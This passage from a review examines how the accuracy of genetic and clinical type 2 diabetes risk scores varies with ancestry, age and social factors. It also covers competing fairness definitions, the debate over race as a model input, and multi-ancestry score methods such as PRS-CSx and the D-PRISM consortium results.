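Each x is the person's distance from the centre along one component. Ding and colleagues trained scores for 84 traits and diseases on 371,018 White British participants in UK Biobank, then applied them to 36,778 people in ATLAS, a biobank in Los Angeles. For each person they estimated

accuracy = 1 − (remaining uncertainty about the person's genetic value / total genetic variance)

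The correlation between distance from the training data and this accuracy averaged −0.95 across the 84 traits. Accuracy also declined with distance within each ancestry group, with average correlations from −0.43 in East Asian Americans to −0.85 in African Americans. Among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the tenth furthest from the training data than in the closest tenth. Accuracy in that furthest tenth was about as low as in the closest tenth of Hispanic and Latino participants, so a person's group label can be a poor guide to how well a score works for them.

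Genetic scores become less accurate with genetic distance from the population they were trained on, whichever population that is. When Ding and colleagues trained scores for simulated traits on UK Biobank participants of Nigerian and Caribbean ancestry, accuracy declined with distance from that group.

The correlation of −0.95 is so strong partly because the accuracy is a model's estimate. The model assumes that variants have the same effects in everyone and cannot account for causal variants missing from the training data, so Ding and colleagues describe its results as an upper bound. They also tested the score against measured height in ATLAS participants grouped by distance, and found a correlation of −0.92 between distance and observed accuracy.

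Genetic distance is a much weaker guide to the error in any one person's prediction. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and actual traits in 69,500 UK Biobank participants outside the White British training group. Distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in squared errors for height, and across traits, socioeconomic measures explained about as much variation as distance did.

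These results are compatible because most of the error for an individual comes from causes that no genetic score measures. Suppose a score explains 20% of the variation in a trait in one group and 5% in another group of the same size. The average squared error rises from 0.80 to 0.95 of the trait's variance. If individual errors follow a bell curve, they vary so much within each group that group membership explains only about 0.4% of the variation in squared errors, despite the fourfold loss of accuracy.

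For type 2 diabetes, Wang, Lin and colleagues classed people as predicted cases if their score was above the 75th percentile of the White British group. Precision, the share of predicted cases who had diabetes, was roughly constant at medium and large distances from the training data. Recall, the share of people with diabetes whom the score identified, generally increased at large distances. Recall can rise without the score ranking distant people better if their average score is higher, because more of them then cross a threshold set in White British people. A higher base rate of diabetes can also keep precision steady while ranking gets worse.

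### What this means for admixed people

Admixed people have recent ancestors from populations that were long separated. An African American, for example, may have inherited one stretch of a chromosome from African ancestors and the next from European ancestors. The proportions of African and European ancestry vary widely from person to person, so a single accuracy figure for African Americans is too high for those with the most African ancestry.

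In ATLAS, 6% of participants fitted no ancestry group, so they would normally get no accuracy figure. Ding and colleagues still calculated their genetic distance and estimated accuracies for height ranging from 0.21 to 0.63.

Hu, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*, studied 8,003 UK Biobank participants with an average of about 84% African and 12% European ancestry. They calculated separate genetic scores from each person's African and European DNA segments, using weights from White British people for both. The European segments predicted traits about as well as they do in Europeans, whereas the African segments had about a third of that predictive power.

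As a rough guide, a score would have 47% of its European predictive power in someone with 20% European ancestry (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ⅓) and 67% in someone with 50%. But two people with the same overall proportions can have different ancestry at the variants that matter most for diabetes, which a single genome-wide distance cannot capture.

### Whether the variants have different effects

If causal variants had very different effects in different populations, better tagging would not be enough to make prediction equally accurate across them. For diabetes, comparisons of Europeans and East Asians suggest that most effects are similar. According to *Genetics of Type 2 Diabetes*, the effects estimated in a Japanese GWAS had a correlation of 0.83 with European estimates, and 94% were in the same direction. In the larger East Asian GWAS, the correlation was 0.87. Random error in the estimates lowers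 such correlations, so the true effects may be more alike. But the 0.87 correlation covers only variants that were significant in both populations, which makes agreement more likely.

Even a consistent difference in effect size between groups may have nothing to do with ancestry. *Evaluation of type 2 diabetes genetic risk variants in Chinese adults* found that effects in China Kadoorie Biobank were on average 19% smaller than in European studies, but also 22% smaller than in other East Asian studies. Study design is the more likely explanation, because the European and other East Asian studies mostly compared selected cases with selected controls, whereas the biobank recruited from the general population.

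*The importance of increasing population diversity in genetic studies* cites results from PAGE, the set of diverse American studies, in which estimated effects at established locations were about 56% weaker in African Americans and 24% weaker in Hispanic and Latino participants. These results do not show that the causal variants act differently, because the estimates are for the detected variants, which are often tags. In the example above, weaker tagging alone reduced the estimated effect by a third.

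Fine-mapping can help separate the two explanations. It uses the pattern of associations across a stretch of DNA to narrow down which variants could be causal, and it leaves fewer candidates in African genomes because their correlated stretches are shorter. Wade and colleagues describe fine-mapping of *TCF7L2*, one of the best-known diabetes genes, that found one signal shared by Africans and Europeans and another specific to Africans. A score built from European data would therefore miss part of the gene's contribution to risk in Africans, even if the shared variant has the same effect in both groups.

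Hu and colleagues tested for differences in effects more directly. If a variant acts differently in people of mainly African ancestry, the DNA segments they inherited from European ancestors should predict traits less well than the same segments do in Europeans. Across 53 measured traits, the estimated correlation of effects between the two groups was 0.98 (±0.07), and no trait differed significantly after correction for the number of tests. Earlier methods gave much lower correlations, including one of about 0.5 across 26 traits. Hu and colleagues suspect that the disagreement may come from how those methods scale and centre the genetic data, but they have not resolved it. They did not test diabetes because their method does not yet handle yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone has a disease.

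*Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* (Aw, Mandla and colleagues, 2025) points out that similar average effects can also hide differences between individuals. Suppose an allele's effect declines steadily from 0.10 in people with only European ancestry to 0.06 in people with only African ancestry. In an admixed sample, carriers of a European segment at that location might average 76% African ancestry overall, and carriers of an African segment 82%. The average effects would be 0.070 and 0.067, so comparing the two kinds of segment would barely reveal the decline. Hu and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares admixed people with Europeans. If this pattern were typical, their estimate would have been about 0.7.

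### Environments and the share of the loss they could explain

Living conditions can reduce a score's accuracy without changing any variant's effect. If a score accounts for 0.1 units of variation in risk and everything else accounts for 0.9, the score explains 10% of the total. Where diet, income and access to care vary more, everything else might account for 1.4 units, and the same score would explain only 6.7%. Living conditions can also change the genetic effects. These influences may help explain why accuracy differed among people of similar ancestry in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues, 2020).

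Wang, Guo and colleagues estimated that differences in tagging and allele frequency accounted for about 82% of the loss of accuracy for type 2 diabetes in people of African ancestry in UK Biobank, leaving the rest for other causes. The standard error was 14 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from just over half to all of the loss. The estimate covers only common variants and scores built from statistically significant variants. All the participants lived in Britain, so environmental differences could matter more when comparing people in Britain with people in Nigeria.

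Tagging and frequency explained less of the loss in other groups. Across the traits with a significant loss, they explained an average of 57% of it in East Asians and 37% in South Asians. Type 2 diabetes was not one of those traits in either group, so these averages do not establish what limits diabetes scores in Asian populations.

The evidence suggests that genetic prediction is less accurate for people of African ancestry mainly because of poor tagging and different allele frequencies, rather than different biology. Better tagging could recover part of the lost accuracy. Recovering the rest depends on finding the risk variants that are common in African populations, which will require much larger GWAS in those populations.

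## Fairness criteria and the use of race in prediction

Better genetic data would narrow the gaps in accuracy between ancestry groups, but it would not settle whether a diabetes model treats them fairly. Researchers define fairness in several ways, and no realistic model can satisfy all of them when diabetes is more common in one group than in another. Much of the dispute over using race in risk calculators is about which definition should take priority.

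### Four definitions of fairness

Suppose a clinic calculates every patient's diabetes risk and offers a blood test to those above a threshold. The model has equal ranking accuracy if its AUC, or its C-index, is the same in every group. Equal ranking accuracy does not guarantee equal access to the test, because a model can rank the members of a group well and still place too many of those who will develop diabetes below the threshold.

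A model is calibrated within groups if its predicted risks match the observed rates in each group. Of the patients given a 10% risk of diabetes, for example, about 10% should develop it, whether they are Asian, Black or White. A doctor then has no reason to treat two patients with the same predicted risk differently because of their race. But calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave everyone their group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but a clinic that used it to decide whom to test would test either everyone in a group or no one.

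Equal error rates require the false-negative and false-positive rates at the testing threshold to be the same across groups. The false-negative rate is the share of future cases whom the clinic does not test, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-cases whom it does. A person's chance of missing a useful test or having an unnecessary one then does not depend on their group. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) defends this approach for preventive care because it gives people with similar medical needs a similar chance of being identified. Huang and colleagues prioritized the false-negative rate in their study of Florida records because type 2 diabetes is preventable.

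Equal net benefit compares how much each group gains from the model, counting both the cases it finds and the unnecessary tests. The usual net benefit formula is a poor basis for comparing groups, as Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does more harm where the disease is more common. They therefore add the group's starting position:

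subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / N

Here p is the share of the group that would develop diabetes without the programme, t is the threshold, N is the group's size, and λ is the proportion by which treatment reduces risk. A value of 1 would mean that diabetes placed no burden on the group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues set λ at 0.58 for a lifestyle programme, based on a prevention trial.

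### Why the definitions conflict

In this example, there are two groups of 10,000 people, and 5% of one group and 10% of the other develop diabetes. The model flags 60% of future cases (its sensitivity) and 10% of non-cases in both groups, so the error rates are equal. The last two rows are based on an assumed threshold of 10% and a λ of 0.58.

| | Group with 5% incidence | Group with 10% incidence |
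|---|---|---|
| Future cases | 500 | 1,000 |
| Future cases flagged | 300 | 600 |
| Non-cases flagged | 950 | 900 |
| Share of flagged people who develop diabetes | 24% | 40% |
| Share of unflagged people who develop diabetes | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| Subgroup net benefit without the programme | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Subgroup net benefit with the programme | 0.961 | 0.929 |

A flagged person has a 24% chance of developing diabetes in one group and a 40% chance in the other. Among people the clinic does not test, the risk is twice as high in the second group. The programme narrows the gap in subgroup net benefit from 0.050 to 0.032.

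The share of flagged people who develop diabetes is the model's positive predictive value (PPV), also called its precision. For each true positive, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. If p is the base rate, FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, true positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. Combining these gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

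If two groups have the same PPV and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. To lower the second group's PPV to 24% while still finding 60% of cases, the model would have to flag 21% of non-cases, or 1,900 people instead of 900. Or it could keep the false-positive rate at 10% but find only 28% of cases. Either change would equalize the PPVs by making the model worse for the group with more diabetes.

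The identity comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of COMPAS, which is a score used in criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly classed Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Its developer replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate. Both findings were correct, since the recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants, and with equal PPVs the error rates therefore had to differ.

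Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a threshold. They required calibration within groups, the same average score for cases in both groups (y), and the same average score for non-cases in both groups (x). In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

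(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If scores are calibrated and the average scores of future cases and of non-cases are the same in both groups, the groups must have the same incidence, unless prediction is perfect and every case scores 1 and every non-case scores 0. For example, if future cases had an average score of 15% in both groups, calibrated scores for non-cases would average 4.5% in a group with 5% incidence and 9.4% in a group with 10%. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal incidence or prediction is nearly perfect.

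The conflict is less strict when only one threshold matters. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) showed that calibrated scores can sometimes produce equal error rates at a single threshold. In every group, the threshold must be above the risk of unflagged people and no higher than the risk of flagged people. In the example above, any threshold above 4.7% and up to 24% would work. The model could assign risks of 24% and 2.3% to flagged and unflagged people in the first group, and 40% and 4.7% in the second. These scores would be calibrated, but they would hide all other differences between individuals. The PPVs would also remain unequal, and equalising error rates usually makes decisions less accurate than they could be.

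### When equal rates make people worse off

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, illustrated this drawback with diabetes screening. They used data on 18,000 adults from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews and examines a representative sample of Americans. They estimated each person's risk of having diabetes from age, BMI, and race or ethnicity, and assumed that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%.

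With that threshold, a clinic would screen 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of Black and 76% of White adults. To screen 85% of every group instead, it would need thresholds of about 1% for White adults and 2.5% for Asian adults. It would then screen some White adults whose risk is too low to justify the test and leave out some Asian adults whose risk is high enough.

Equalising false-negative rates has a similar effect. With a 1.5% risk threshold for everyone, the clinic would miss 1.7% of White adults with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian adults with it. Thresholds of 0.9% for White adults and 2.5% for Asian adults would make both rates 0.7%. The clinic would then test a White adult with a 1% risk but not an Asian adult with a 2% risk.

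Adding race to a model can make it fairer by one definition and less fair by another. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race in 4,230 patients. Adding race improved calibration in Black patients, bringing the slope from 1.51 to 1.09, where 1 is ideal. It also narrowed the largest difference in AUC between groups from 0.073 to 0.047. But the largest difference in false-positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points, because the model flagged more patients in the groups where cancer returned more often. Net benefit rose for Asian and Hispanic patients and fell slightly for Black and White patients.

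### Precision, recall and genetic distance

The identity points to a possible drawback in the pattern that Wang, Lin and colleagues found for diabetes polygenic scores. Among people whose ancestry was far from that of the White British training group, precision stayed roughly constant while recall (sensitivity) generally rose. The higher recall may mean only that the score flags more of these people, not that it works better for them.

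Suppose that precision is 20% in both groups, but the base rate is 5% in the first group and 10% in the second, and recall is 40% in the first and 60% in the second. By the identity, the false-positive rate would be 8% in the first group and 27% in the second. The score would correctly flag a larger share of cases in the second group, but it would also wrongly flag more than three times the share of non-cases.

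Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest prioritizing recall when an intervention is safe and widely available, and precision when a treatment is risky. By that reasoning, higher recall matters more if doctors use the score to offer blood tests than if they use it to prescribe drugs. The diabetes result is also uncertain. The researchers divided 69,500 people into 250 groups by genetic distance, with an average of only about 22 cases in each. They identified cases from hospital codes, so missed diagnoses could affect the trend.

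The same study found that socioeconomic measures explain prediction accuracy for individuals about as well as genetic distance does, but it tested 15 measured traits, such as height and LDL cholesterol, and not diabetes. For 11 of these traits, average prediction error rose steadily with neighbourhood deprivation, and for most traits deprivation explained more of the variation in errors than genetic distance did. An audit that compared only ancestry groups would miss such differences between rich and poor areas.

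### Three American risk tools

Clinical scores that use no DNA can also be miscalibrated between racial groups. In *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023) applied three tools to 9,987 adults without diagnosed diabetes (8,674 White and 1,313 Black) who took part in NHANES between 1999 and 2010. The ARIC model predicts diabetes over nine years and the Framingham Offspring Risk Score over eight, and both use fasting glucose. The Prediabetes Risk Test is a short questionnaire that the American national prevention programme uses to find people who may already have prediabetes or diabetes.

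| Tool | Includes race | Predicted risk divided by observed risk, White adults | Predicted risk divided by observed risk, Black adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIC | Yes | 2.31 | 1.22 |
| Framingham | No | Above 1 | Below 1 |
| Prediabetes Risk Test | No | 9.51 | 5.05 |

For the 1999–2000 participants, the Framingham score predicted that 7% of White and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes within eight years. The observed figures were 5% and 8%. Researchers had developed the score in a population that was 99% White.

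The ARIC model overestimated risk for both Black and White adults. Dividing every prediction by 2.31 would correct the average for White adults but reduce the average prediction for Black adults to about half their observed risk. The model was miscalibrated even though it includes race and adds to the estimated risk of Black patients, so including race does not guarantee calibration in a new population.

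The ratios for the Prediabetes Risk Test are not comparable with the others. Cronjé and colleagues divided the share of people the test flagged, about half the population, by the share who developed diabetes over eight years. The test also screens for prediabetes, so a ratio well above 1 is expected. The difference between groups is more useful than the size of the ratios. The test flagged more White adults than Black adults relative to the number in each group who developed diabetes.

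NHANES did not follow its participants over time, so the observed risks came from the US Diabetes Surveillance System. Cronjé and colleagues could therefore compare group averages but could not test whether the tools ranked individuals correctly or had equal error rates. The comparison could also be distorted if diabetes went undiagnosed more often in some groups than in others, although they considered this a minor concern because national data showed no clear difference in detection.

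Age may be a larger problem. The surveillance rates in the paper are adjusted to a standard age distribution, but the predictions are for participants at their actual ages, and the Black participants were about five years younger on average. Age adjustment tends to raise the observed rate for a younger group and lower it for an older one. This mismatch could explain some of the difference between 2.31 and 1.22, though probably not all of it.

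### What race-blind screening costs

A race-aware model uses race as an input, and a race-blind model does not. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5. A race-blind model based on age and BMI estimates the risk at 1.15%, below the 1.5% screening threshold, but the real risk for such patients is close to 2%. For a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5, the same model estimates 1.9% when the real risk is 1.3%. Screening based on this model would therefore include the White patient but not the Asian patient, whose risk is higher.

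Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, used the same survey to estimate how much such mistakes matter. They assumed that detecting a case is worth 70 times the cost of screening one person. The expected gain from screening, in units of that cost, is then

gain = 70 × risk − 1

Screening is worthwhile when the risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4%. If a test costs $100, including the patient's time, testing someone with a 2% risk has an expected gain of $40. Testing someone with a 1.3% risk has an expected loss of $9. Errors near the threshold lose little money because the expected benefit of a test there is close to its cost.

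| Group | Same recommendation from both models | Average gain per person from including race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

Asian adults gain most because the race-blind model underestimates their risk most. It also underestimates risk in Black and Hispanic adults, but very few of them have estimates close enough to the threshold for correcting the error to change the recommendation.

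The gains are small partly because the threshold is so low that about 85% of adults would be screened under either model. Coots and colleagues also considered a shortage in which only the half of Americans at highest risk could be tested, which would raise the threshold to about 6%. People below that threshold would lose much more by not being tested, since testing someone with a 5% risk has an expected gain of $250. The benefit of including race would then be about ten times as large for racial minorities.

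*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), by the same team, found a similar pattern for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. At least 95% of people received the same recommendation with or without race, but the gains from including race were much larger when treatment was rationed. Those calculations assumed that the race-aware models were accurate, and the ARIC results suggest that this assumption is not always safe.

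Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found a more noticeable effect in a model for referring people to a lifestyle programme. They used data from 477,558 UK Biobank participants and set the threshold at a 15% risk of diabetes within five years. The table shows subgroup net benefit multiplied by 10,000.

| Group | No programme | Race-aware model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
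| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Removing ethnicity from the model cut Asian participants' gain by 32 points (95% confidence interval 16 to 49), which was more than half of it. The race-aware model narrowed the gap between Asian and White participants by 48 points, to 373 points. A smaller gap alone does not show that a policy has helped anyone, since referring a random 5% of people harmed both groups with unnecessary referrals and thereby narrowed the gap by 25 points.

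The two studies are compatible. In both, Asian people get most of the benefit of including ethnicity in the model, and the size of that benefit depends on the threshold and on what the programme offers. The UK Biobank estimates for Black participants are less certain because this group made up only 1.6% of the sample.

### Objections to race as an input

Critics of race-based medicine object that race is a social label and a poor substitute for the causes of disease. Race can also be a crude predictor. A model with a single "Asian" category would treat Korean and Filipino Americans alike, although diagnosed diabetes is twice as common among Filipino Americans. Cronjé and colleagues also describe concerns that including race in a model may encourage racial profiling or lead doctors to see the effects of inequality as fixed biological facts. Some patients may trust a calculator less if it changes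 their result because of their race.

Past practice supports these objections. Equations for lung function used to set a lower normal range for Black patients, so doctors could mistake damage from pollution or hazardous work for healthy variation. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, report that medical societies have since removed race from equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Two societies refused to remove race from their tools for chest surgery and fractures, judging that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved groups.

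Race-specific equations for lung function made some Black patients seem healthier than they were, which could delay treatment. In diabetes screening, including race usually raises the estimated risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, so more of them qualify for a test. The objection that using race can withhold care therefore applies less to diabetes screening, but the concerns about stigma and crude racial categories still apply.

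An equation that leaves out race still carries assumptions about why racial groups differ. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that the new race-free equation for lung function works as if harmful exposures accounted for 62% of the difference between Black and White Americans. They also found that none of seven medical society documents on race in clinical equations cited research on algorithmic fairness, even though that field's impossibility results apply to decisions about whether to include race.

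### Replies and alternatives

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) give the most direct reply in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*. They argue that patients of all races do better when doctors use every characteristic that improves prediction, including race. Their utilitarian analysis judges decisions by their total effect on welfare. The conclusion is hard to avoid if a prediction affects patients only through the care they receive, but it is weaker if using race also reduces trust or changes how doctors treat people. Coots and colleagues take an intermediate position, suggesting that such harms could justify leaving race out where the clinical gain is small.

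Including race in a model can also correct for unequal records. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research by Zink and colleagues on family history, which health records capture less well for some groups. If doctors record diabetic relatives less often for Black patients, a blank family history is weaker evidence of low risk for them than for White patients. A model that includes race can account for this difference, but a race-blind model treats a blank history the same way for everyone.

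Many people on both sides of the debate over using race would prefer to measure whatever race stands in for. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains when this would work. If people with the same recorded risk factors have the same risk in every group, the best race-blind model is calibrated in each group, and adding race does not improve its predictions. If an unrecorded cause differs between groups, the best race-blind model will be miscalibrated for some of them. Even a model that makes the best possible predictions for each group will usually have different error rates across groups, so unequal error rates do not prove that a model is faulty.

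For lung function, better measurements can only partly replace race. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) found that adding race reduced prediction errors for Black participants in UK Biobank by 47% when the model included height, and by 25% when it also included sitting height, waist circumference and immigration status. In NHANES, adding race had almost no benefit once the model included waist circumference, but it reduced errors by 11% when the model also included immigration status.

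The measurements now available do not seem to capture all the differences in diabetes risk between groups. Coots and colleagues tested a race-blind model that added sex, waist circumference, family history, depression, income, health insurance and food security to age and BMI, and it was still miscalibrated between groups. South Asian patients in South London also still had a large excess of diabetes after adjustment for similar factors. Cronjé and colleagues recommend adding education, health literacy and other social factors to the American tools. That may help Black patients, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect it to correct the underestimates for Asian patients.

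American law does not settle whether prediction tools should use race. A 2024 federal rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (Code of Federal Regulations), requires the health care providers it covers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it does not ban such tools. Providers had to comply by May 2025, though the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the government's enforcement plans as unclear. In 2026 the health department stopped using disparate impact, meaning unequal effects from a neutral rule, as a test of discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). This change may make it harder to challenge neutral tools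 with unequal effects, such as a race-blind calculator that underestimates risk in Asian patients.

### Gaps by age

Audits that compare only racial groups can miss larger differences. Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, trained boosted trees on 15,685 NHANES participants, using eight predictors that need no blood test, and then tested the model on 1,285,783 respondents to an American telephone survey. Both datasets record whether people already have diabetes, so the study tested detection of existing disease, not prediction of new cases.

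| Group | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the telephone survey | 0.717 |
| Aged 18–39 | 0.742 |
| Aged 40–59 | 0.728 |
| Aged 60 and over | 0.607 |
| Men | 0.723 |
| Women | 0.712 |
| Normal weight | 0.735 |
| Obese | 0.698 |

The gap was 0.135 between the youngest and oldest groups, 0.037 between people of normal weight and people with obesity, and 0.011 between men and women. Pall and colleagues could not compare racial groups because race was missing for 44% of people in the telephone survey. Race was still one of the model's eight inputs. The researchers filled in missing values for such variables with the most common category, so the model may have been tested with the wrong race for many people.

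Pall and colleagues conclude that the model serves older people worst, although they have the highest risk. The model does rank older people least accurately, but it could still miss a smaller share of diabetes cases among them than among younger people. Suppose that 3% of the youngest group and 22% of the oldest have diabetes, that the model is calibrated, and that scores follow bell curves of equal width. With the published AUCs and a threshold of 10%, the model would flag more than 99% of older people with diabetes but only about 18% of younger people with the disease. It would also flag almost every older person without diabetes, so it would be little use for choosing which older people to test.

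The exact figures should be treated with caution. The paper reports no significant difference in AUC between men and women, although the two confidence intervals do not overlap. The AUC for all participants is also lower than the AUC in either of the younger age groups, which is surprising for a model whose strongest predictor is age. But Guo and colleagues also found that polygenic scores for diabetes were less accurate in older people, so a decline in accuracy with age is plausible.

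Most fairness audits require researchers to choose the groups in advance. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) instead uses a method that searches the data for groups in which a model performs differently. Across six models that predict death after a heart attack, age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure were consistently associated with differences in performance. A similar search in diabetes models could reveal gaps by age, income or completeness of medical records that an audit by race alone would miss.

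## Training scores on several ancestries

An audit can identify the people for whom a diabetes model works badly, but improving the model's genetic part for them requires better variant weights. For most non-European ancestry groups, researchers can take weights from European GWAS, which are very large but reflect European linkage disequilibrium, or from GWAS of the group itself, which match the group genetically but are small. Newer methods use both sources of weights.

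### How PRS-CSx combines ancestries

*Improving Polygenic Prediction in Ancestrally Diverse Populations* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced PRS-CSx, the method used to build the largest recent diabetes scores. It extends PRS-CS, which shrinks noisy estimates of variant effects towards zero, from one population to several.

Analysts start with separate GWAS results for each ancestry group and a linkage disequilibrium panel to match each one. The method then links the groups through a shared prior. In the notation used earlier for PRS-CS, the prior for variant j in population k is

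βⱼₖ ~ N(0, (σₖ²/Nₖ) × φψⱼ)

The effect β, the unexplained variation σ² and the sample size N differ between populations, but the shrinkage parameters φ and ψ are the same for all of them. Data from every population therefore help estimate whether a variant is likely to matter, but each population has its own estimate of the variant's effect.

For a variant uncorrelated with any other, the weight is again the GWAS estimate multiplied by φψ / (1 + φψ). Suppose a small African GWAS gives an estimate of 0.06, which is too noisy to distinguish from chance. With the African data alone, φψ would be 0.05 and the weight only 0.003. Now suppose a large European GWAS gives strong evidence for the same variant and raises the shared φψ to 0.8. The African weight becomes 0.027, about nine times as large, but it is still calculated by shrinking the African estimate, not the European one.

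Sharing ψ across populations is a disadvantage when a variant affects diabetes in only one of them, because weak results in the others lower the variant's ψ. But a variant that is absent or very rare in the other populations has its own ψ in the population where it is common.

This step produces one score per GWAS population. In the last step, analysts calculate all of these scores for people in a tuning cohort from the group they want to serve, and use regression to find the best combination:

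S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₖSₖ

A group's final score can therefore weight the European component more heavily than the group's own component if the European one predicts better. The analysts repeat this for several values of φ and keep the best.

Fitting the combination separately for each group has the drawback that someone must assign each patient to a group. Ruan and colleagues also offer a version that gives everyone the same weights and needs no tuning cohort. They expect it to be less accurate, but it may suit patients of mixed ancestry.

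PRS-CSx was tested on 33 body measurements and blood traits, using GWAS from UK Biobank and BioBank Japan. In UK Biobank participants of African ancestry, it typically explained 17% more variation than PRS-CS trained on UK Biobank alone. Much of this gain came from using two GWAS. The shared prior added only 7% over running PRS-CS on each GWAS separately and then combining the scores.

For 14 of the traits, Ruan and colleagues could also add results from PAGE, whose participants are largely African American and Hispanic. Adding these results raised the variation that the scores explained in people of African ancestry by another 28%, although PAGE alone was usually too small to give a good score. The scores were still much less accurate in people of African ancestry than in Europeans.

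### The problem with pooling results first

A simpler approach is to average the GWAS results from all ancestries and build a single score from the averages. Larger studies get more weight, so the score mostly reflects Europeans.

In the earlier example, a tag variant's correlation with the causal variant is 0.95 in one population and 0.63 in another. If the causal effect is 0.1 in both, the tag's best weights are about 0.095 and 0.063. If the first population has 1,486,934 GWAS participants and the second has 128,695, which are the numbers of European and African ancestry participants in the largest recent diabetes study, the pooled weight would be about 0.092. This is nearly right for the first population but almost 50% too high for the second.

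Pooling also leaves no suitable linkage disequilibrium panel, because the averaged results reflect a mixture of correlations that exists in no real population. Ruan and colleagues therefore advise against pooling when separate results are available. Many research groups publish only pooled results, so others have to use those.

### The D-PRISM study

In April 2026, Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues in the international consortium D-PRISM (Diabetes Polygenic Risk Scores in Multiple ancestries) published a study that combined 125 GWAS datasets, with 359,819 cases of type 2 diabetes and 1,825,729 controls. They tuned their polygenic risk scores in one further cohort per ancestry group (42,784 people in total) and tested them in at least four others per group (164,972 people).

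Their 2025 preprint describes 41% of the GWAS participants as non-European, and Mass General Research Institute gives a figure of over 40%. The participant counts in the published paper put the non-European share at only 32%, with people of African ancestry making up 6%. The European share is still smaller than usual. *Bridging the diversity gap*, a 2023 paper, reports that Europeans typically make up around 80% of GWAS participants and that this share had not fallen in recent years.

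The consortium also built new linkage disequilibrium panels. The standard panel covers a set of common variants that tag other variants poorly outside Europe, and its correlations come from a few hundred people per group. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues chose a larger set with the program TagIt, which looks for variants that tag well in several populations. The new set covered up to twice as many of the variants in the 1000 Genomes Project. Coverage rose sevenfold for variants with a frequency of 1% to 5% in people of African ancestry. The researchers also recalculated the correlations from more than 8,000 people in biobanks and other cohorts. In every group, the best score used the larger variant set, the new correlations or both.

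They then compared three kinds of score: one from a GWAS of the same ancestry as the people tested, one from the European GWAS alone, and one that combined all five ancestries with PRS-CSx. The last three columns give odds ratios per SD.

| People tested | GWAS participants of that ancestry | Same-ancestry score | European score | Multi-ancestry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African or African American | 128,695 | 1.38 | 1.75 | 1.73 |
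| Admixed American | 82,013 | 1.64 | 3.07 | 2.82 |
| East Asian | 400,683 | 2.19 | Predicted less well than the same-ancestry score | 2.45 |
| European | 1,486,934 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.36 |
| South Asian | 87,223 | 1.61 | 2.21 | 2.23 |

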